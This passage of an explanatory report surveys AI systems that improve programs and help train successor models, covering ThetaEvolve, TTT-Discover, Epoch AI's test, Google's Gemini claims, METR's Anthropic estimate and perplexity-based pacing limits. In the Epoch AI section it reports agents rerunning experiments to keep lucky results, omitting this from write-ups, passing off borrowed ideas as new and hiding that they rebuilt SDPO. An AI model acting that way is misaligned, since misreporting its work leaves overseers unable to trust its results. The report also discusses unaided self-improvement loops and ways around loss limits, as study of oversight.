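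This could teach the model to repeat a good program from memory, so ThetaEvolve also penalises any child that matches a program in the archive, ignoring comments.

Wang and colleagues ran the system with and without training, three times each. The table shows average results for a model with 8 billion parameters. The version with frozen weights ran longer and produced 51,200 programs, compared with 33,280 for the version with training.

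| Problem | With training | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.635984 | 2.635954 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9444 | 0.9418 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5210 | 1.5491 |
| Determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix, scaled (higher) | 0.5696 | 0.5515 |

Training helped on all four problems, but the comparison leaves out the computation needed to update the weights. The gain was larger for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On circle packing, it averaged 2.350 with training and 2.099 without, even though the frozen version produced three times as many programs. The model's best packing scored 2.523, which is worse than the 2.541 from a simple layout made by hand.

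ThetaEvolve's records are weaker evidence that training helps. Both the trained and the frozen 8-billion-parameter models beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing, and the record on the first autocorrelation inequality came from a frozen model that started from AlphaEvolve's solution.

Two further tests help explain what the training taught. In one, the researchers rewarded the small model only for producing a properly formatted edit that changed the program. It did no better than the frozen model, so learning the format doesn't explain the gains. In the other, they trained it only on edits to the starting program. It did worse than the frozen model with an archive, because a single reply so rarely turns a crude program into an excellent one that the model has almost nothing to learn from.

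### Rewarding the best attempt

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training signal. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, tries to raise the average reward. A search for a record needs only one excellent program, so their system, TTT-Discover, favours the highest scores in each group. Its signal is approximately

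A_i = e^(βr_i) / average of e^(βr) − 1,

where a larger β puts more weight on the best programs. The full version also has a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose a group contains three valid packings and one with overlapping circles, which TTT-Discover gives a reward of 0. With β = 20, the signals are as follows.

| Program | ThetaEvolve's signal | TTT-Discover's signal |
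|---|---|---|
| Valid, 2.50 | +0.53 | −0.64 |
| Valid, 2.55 | +0.58 | −0.02 |
| Valid, 2.60 | +0.62 | +1.66 |
| Overlapping circles | −1.73 | −1.00 |

ThetaEvolve reinforces all three valid programs almost equally, so the model mainly learns to avoid overlaps, whereas TTT-Discover reinforces only the best program. In practice, TTT-Discover adjusts β during the run, because too high a value early on makes training unstable and too low a value later makes the signal fade.

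TTT-Discover also favours starting programs that have had an excellent child, even if their other children were poor. It gives a bonus to programs it has rarely tried, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does for agents with few children.

A run has 50 steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and training changes only a small set of weights added to it.

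### What the archive and the training each contribute

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on one task, which was to speed up a GPU kernel for an operation used in the protein-structure model AlphaFold. The fastest human-written kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

| Trains the weights | Builds on earlier programs | Fastest kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, favouring the best | Yes | 1,203 |
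| Yes, raising the average | Yes | 1,986 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes, favouring the best | No | 5,274 |
| No | No | 5,352 |

Building on earlier programs made the biggest difference, and training achieved almost nothing without it. When the search did build on earlier programs, training to raise the average helped only slightly, while training to favour the best programs cut the time by a further 42% compared with the frozen model. Each figure comes from one run on one task, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the large ones agree with ThetaEvolve's finding that training needs an archive.

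The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, TTT-Discover improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Independent samples from the same model with frozen weights reached 0.380906, achieving more than a third of that gain. TTT-Discover also set a record on the first autocorrelation inequality, but fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second. On the task of removing noise from biological data, it scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two datasets, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for OpenEvolve with the same frozen model. OpenEvolve might have done better with more room for its prompts, because their length caused many of the model's replies to be cut off.

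### GAE and the search for an equation

*GAE* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) combined training of the weights with a separate controller that suggests what kind of edit to make. The task was to find an equation that gives an oscillating object's acceleration from its position, its speed and the time.

GAE converts each parent equation into a graph of its operations, such as addition and multiplication. A small neural network summarises the graph, and the controller uses the summary to choose a type of edit, such as replacing an operation. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then writes eight new equations. An equation's reward is its improvement over the parent, and the system updates all of the model's weights after every group of eight.

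After 150 rounds, GAE's average error on data from a new time period was about 10^−7.1, compared with 10^−3.9 for OpenEvolve with the same model and frozen weights. GAE's error was more than 1,000 times smaller, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because GAE also had the controller and ran three times, while OpenEvolve ran once. PACEvolve, which also kept its weights frozen, reached 10^−6.1 with a different model, even though it produced only one candidate per round to GAE's eight. In an earlier study, PACEvolve's best run reached 10^−8.2 with 1,000 rounds, although the set-up may have differed.

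### Why the result is a specialist

TTT-Discover trains a model only as a means of finding a program. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the model may do badly on average, as long as one attempt sets a record. A successor model, by contrast, has to answer many different requests well, usually on the first attempt.

The training data are just as narrow, because all 25,600 attempts in a run address the same problem. The updates therefore strengthen whatever raises that one score. If an update made the model better at packing circles but worse at translation, the evaluator would not detect the loss. TTT-Discover's penalty for moving away from the original model limits such damage, but it doesn't reward any other skill. The method also needs a score that rises gradually, and many tasks a general model performs don't have one.

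A model trained on one problem can still be useful for others. Wang and colleagues froze the small model they had trained on circle packing and used it to search on other mathematical problems. It did better on average than the original model, and often as well as models trained on those problems. It had apparently learned something general about improving programs, although this generality is modest because the new tasks also involved editing short programs to raise a mathematical score.

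ThetaEvolve suggests training on several such problems at once, and possibly including this in the general training that models receive after learning to predict text. People would still have to choose the problems and check that the model had kept its other abilities. In ThetaEvolve, people also wrote the rule that turns scores into weight updates, and the model could not change it.

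## Training a successor model: Epoch AI's test and Google's account of Gemini

Autoresearch tunes a tiny language model in five-minute runs, and ThetaEvolve trains a specialist on a single problem. A company replacing its leading model needs a successor that can handle almost any request, and few of the decisions involved in building one can be scored within minutes. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The agents fell far short. The following month, the head of Google DeepMind said that AI improving itself had driven the latest gains in Gemini. That claim is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because AI can do much of the work on a new model without being able to do all of it.

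### From an idea to a released model

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that people do at a leading AI company. They range from watching a training run for faults to deciding whether a promising recipe deserves a larger trial. The table below groups the work into eight steps and marks which steps a search could score.

| Step | Example of a decision | Quick, trustworthy score? |
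|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Whether to work on data or on reasoning | No |
| Data | How much code to include | Partly, from small trials |
| Architecture and training method | How to connect the network's layers | Partly, from small trials |
| Small trials | Which changes to test at a larger scale | Quick, but may not hold at full size |
| Large training run | Whether to go back after a fault | Trustworthy, but slow |
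| Later training | Which skills and behaviour to reward | Yes for code and mathematics with checkable answers, otherwise rarely |
| Evaluation | Whether the model is better, and safe | Quick for benchmarks, not for safety |
| Release | Whether to replace the old model | No |

The steps overlap, and researchers often return to an earlier step after a bad result late on. Some of the underlying engineering has an ideal score for evolutionary search, such as a kernel's running time. This is how AlphaEvolve could cut Gemini's training time by 1% without making any of the decisions in the table.

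Data is harder to score than code, and it seems to matter more than the design of the network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The models had learned from different text, so they could not be compared by how well they predicted text. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier. The experiment covered only small training runs, so the ratio may differ for large ones.

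A large training run on text and code gives a model most of its knowledge. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to use that knowledge. A program can check a numerical answer or test code, but it can't check in the same way whether advice is honest or a long document is useful.

### What it costs to choose among 80 designs

The Darwin Gödel Machine could test 80 agents for about $22,000 because the underlying model's weights never changed. Choosing among 80 designs for a successor model by training each one would cost a company more.

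The table uses invented figures for the price of an hour on one GPU ($2) and the size of a full training run (50,000 GPUs for 90 days), though *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. The middle row uses a real figure. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, puts one run of its small pretraining task at 18,432 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or three days on 256 of them.

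| Training time per design | GPUs per design | GPU-hours for 80 | Cost for 80 | Time, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 7 | $13 | 7 hours |
| 3 days | 256 | 1.5 million | $2.9 million | 8 months |
| 90 days | 50,000 | 8.6 billion | $17 billion | 20 years |

Training all 80 full-size models at once would cut the wait to 90 days, but it would take four million GPUs.

Staged evaluation avoids most of this expense. The company could give every design the five-minute test, train the best eight for three days each, and use only the winner for a full run. Selection would then cost about $295,000, or 0.14% of the $216 million for the full run. Human researchers already work roughly this way. The cost of training therefore doesn't rule out an automated loop, but the loop could test almost no designs at full size and would have to choose them based on small trials.

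### How small trials mislead

Some training methods help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. Its hypothetical network design is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

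A rival change might make small runs 1.3 times as efficient and do nothing for large ones. A company that relied on a small trial would pick the rival and give up a design that makes a $216 million run as good as an $864 million one. Davidson still expects such methods to slow automated progress only slightly. He bases this on a guess about how AI companies measure their own gains, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether the guess is right.

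Small trials lose information even when they don't favour any particular kind of method. Suppose the quality of the 80 designs at full size follows a normal distribution. If a company could measure that quality exactly and picked the best design, its pick would be, on average, 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. If it picks the design with the best small-trial score instead, and those scores and full-size quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected advantage is 2.43ρ standard deviations.

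| Correlation with full-size quality | Expected advantage of the winner | Full-size tests that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.43 standard deviations | 80 |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | About 42 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | Fewer than 2 |

The proxy scores in *InferenceEvolve* correlated with the true scores at between 0.50 and 0.97, so the middle rows are realistic for at least one kind of problem. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the small trials are good value, because five full-size tests would cost more than $1 billion here. But a loop that relied on them would often train the wrong successor, and the mistake would show only after the full run.

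### Epoch AI's test

Trials can only rank ideas that someone has already proposed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can also come up with the ideas. Epoch AI picked a training method from a recent paper, chose models that had never seen the paper, and asked them to invent something that worked as well.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks gives each attempt a single number, such as 0 for a program that fails its tests. That number doesn't show which line was wrong. SDPO uses the error message that the computer usually produces. The model reads the message and then acts as its own teacher, which gives training a signal about each part of the attempt.

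OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each tried to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to generate ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed above, the computing cost $6,000 per model, about a sixth of the cost of one three-day trial in the earlier table.

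On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's would have scored 51.5. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

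Both models made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky ones, which is the same error as trusting the best of fifty noisy scores. The transcripts show that both recognised the effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye don't decide whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

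In a loop without people, the false gains reported in the write-ups would be a bigger problem than the low scores. Researchers at Epoch AI read the submissions and excluded those gains. If the model that ran the experiments had also chosen the changes for the next training run, it would have included the useless ones.

By the time Epoch AI finished, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI could therefore no longer use these models to test whether a model would invent SDPO, but it could test whether they could implement it. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original, so the models still had difficulty implementing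 a known idea as well as finding one.

The test has used only one human method so far, SDPO, which is hard to match. It comes from a paper that succeeded, and nobody counted the human projects that failed in the same months. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen short of it. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test with other methods.

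### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

SDPO could at least be measured, but much research has no agreed metric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such research. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model calls, further credit for GPUs and full internet access. The people who wrote each paper then reviewed what the agent had written.

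They rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial plans were close to what the human authors had tried. But they tested those plans on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, got negative results, and presented these as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major change of course after that. They finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

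The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents usually responded by adding a caveat. An evolutionary archive would have kept their earlier ideas available, but a search cannot rank drafts using a reviewer that rejects all of them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, drawing conclusions that don't follow from the evidence is a fault regardless of who wrote the paper. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and agent software probably doesn't explain them.

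### What Google has said about Gemini

Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind since August 2026. In an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November, he gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, describes the process as AI systems helping researchers to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that it runs on its own.

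Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. They differ in how they balance speed, cost and depth of reasoning, so they don't count as four successive generations.

According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), agents do more than help with coding: they already control part of the computing used to develop the next versions of Gemini. Whoever controls research computing decides which experiments happen, and in most AI companies that is a senior person's job. How much this matters depends on how large the agents' part is and what they may do with it. An agent that schedules small trials within a fixed allowance has a very different role from one that can start a large training run.

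Coverage of the interview gives neither of those facts. It also includes no estimate of how much of Gemini's improvement came from AI assistance and how much from more chips, more data or the work of Google's staff, and no comparison with a model developed without AI assistance. Kavukcuoglu knows far more about this than any outsider, but he has a commercial reason to present Google's models as able to build their successors.

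The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's critical safety thresholds for both automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by the end of 2027 at about 30%.

In July 2026, OpenAI made a similar claim about a narrower piece of work. It announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of another model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document describing the model's abilities and safety doesn't mention this. Luna was not a successor in the sense used here because it was smaller than Sol.

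### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Outside measurements are rarer than company statements. The best comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff saw internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

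The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes models from other companies. It is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning took effect there a year later than at OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid to late 2024. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the reason, and the usual explanation for OpenAI's speed-up is this kind of reinforcement learning.

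This fits METR's account better than it first appears to, because METR also thought other causes had probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. The two accounts differ mainly on 2026, and the evidence that might settle the difference is largely confidential.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that are easier to examine. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after the large training run but before any later training. The measure, log-perplexity, is like autoresearch's bits per byte, but it averages over tokens instead of bytes and uses natural logarithms. Lower is again better. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

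The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each log-perplexity into the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
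| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.11 would take five years at the old rate and between eight and nine months at the new one.

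The curve would look the same whoever had done the research, so it doesn't show whether AI contributed to its own development. Pachocki does think that AI could help to bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. gw attributes the bend to OpenAI fixing a problem that had kept it from scaling up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI then applied two years of research by its human staff at once, and had plenty of unused computing power on which to train larger models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power used, which would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs.

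The bend could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a change that can shift a score averaged over tokens.

Loss can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 is barely ahead of GPT-4, a model almost three years older and much less capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two models with roughly the same pretraining loss: GPT-4o, which scored 127 on an index of capabilities, and o3, which scored 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of that gain.

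In 2026 the mismatch is reversed, with a sevenfold acceleration in the loss data but no similar break in two broad indexes of capability. On 5 December METR researchers offered a hypothesis, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which loss doesn't capture. Until someone tests this, the acceleration in loss is poor evidence that capabilities accelerated as much, and even weaker evidence that the models caused the acceleration.

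### Assisted development and an unaided loop

Epoch AI uses a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much AI automates each of its sixty-odd tasks. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The automation that Google and METR describe fits levels 2 to 4. A loop that trains and selects its own successor would need level 5 for every task it could not skip, including judging whether the new model is good enough to take over. None of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has described such a loop.

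A large speed-up is possible without one. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work six times as fast and people do the other 40% at their old pace. The total time becomes

0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5,

so the company moves twice as fast, like Anthropic in METR's central estimate, while people still do two-fifths of the original work. Measuring the pace alone can't show how close a company is to removing them. As with Gemini's training kernel, the untouched part sets the limit. If AI did its 60% instantly, the company would still be only 2.5 times as fast as before.

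Removing people also means they can't correct the agent's mistakes. Suppose a successor needs all eight steps in the earlier table to go right, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It would get all eight right 43% of the time, or 17% of the time if its success rate per step were 80%. An agent with the same error rate is a useful assistant when a person checks each step.

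### Technical, economic and deliberate barriers

At present, technical barriers seem to be the main limit. The agents in the two research tests had computing time left, money left or both, and no rule kept them from a better answer. They lacked good ideas, persistence with hard ones and honest accounting of results. A larger budget would help little with these problems, and could make the accounting worse because more runs would produce more lucky results. The technical barriers are also the most likely to weaken soon, since each new generation of models has done better on research tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so outsiders may notice the change late.

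The cost of training rules out running the Darwin Gödel Machine's kind of search over complete successors, with 80 full training runs and an archive of the results, but it doesn't rule out using agents to design successors. AI companies have never chosen models through such a search. They pay for one large run at a time whether a person or an agent picked the design, and the run would be better value if agents made better choices. The expense gives people a natural point of control, because somebody has to approve spending hundreds of millions of dollars. It also makes mistakes slow to appear and expensive to undo.

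Developers impose some of the remaining barriers by choice. 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, reports Kavukcuoglu as saying that Google will not withdraw human oversight completely, so that it can keep control of systems more capable than people. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that AI companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" while they remain unsure how to align their models. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

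These commitments have not yet been tested in the situation they are meant for, in which an unaided loop would work and a competitor might be about to start one. They are also open to interpretation, since "human oversight" could mean a researcher who reads every result or a manager who approves a budget once a quarter.

A limit on loss would be more precise, but easier to get around. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several but would put other proposals first. They point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could work on that instead, and could use the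 wait to look for better ways to train the next model.
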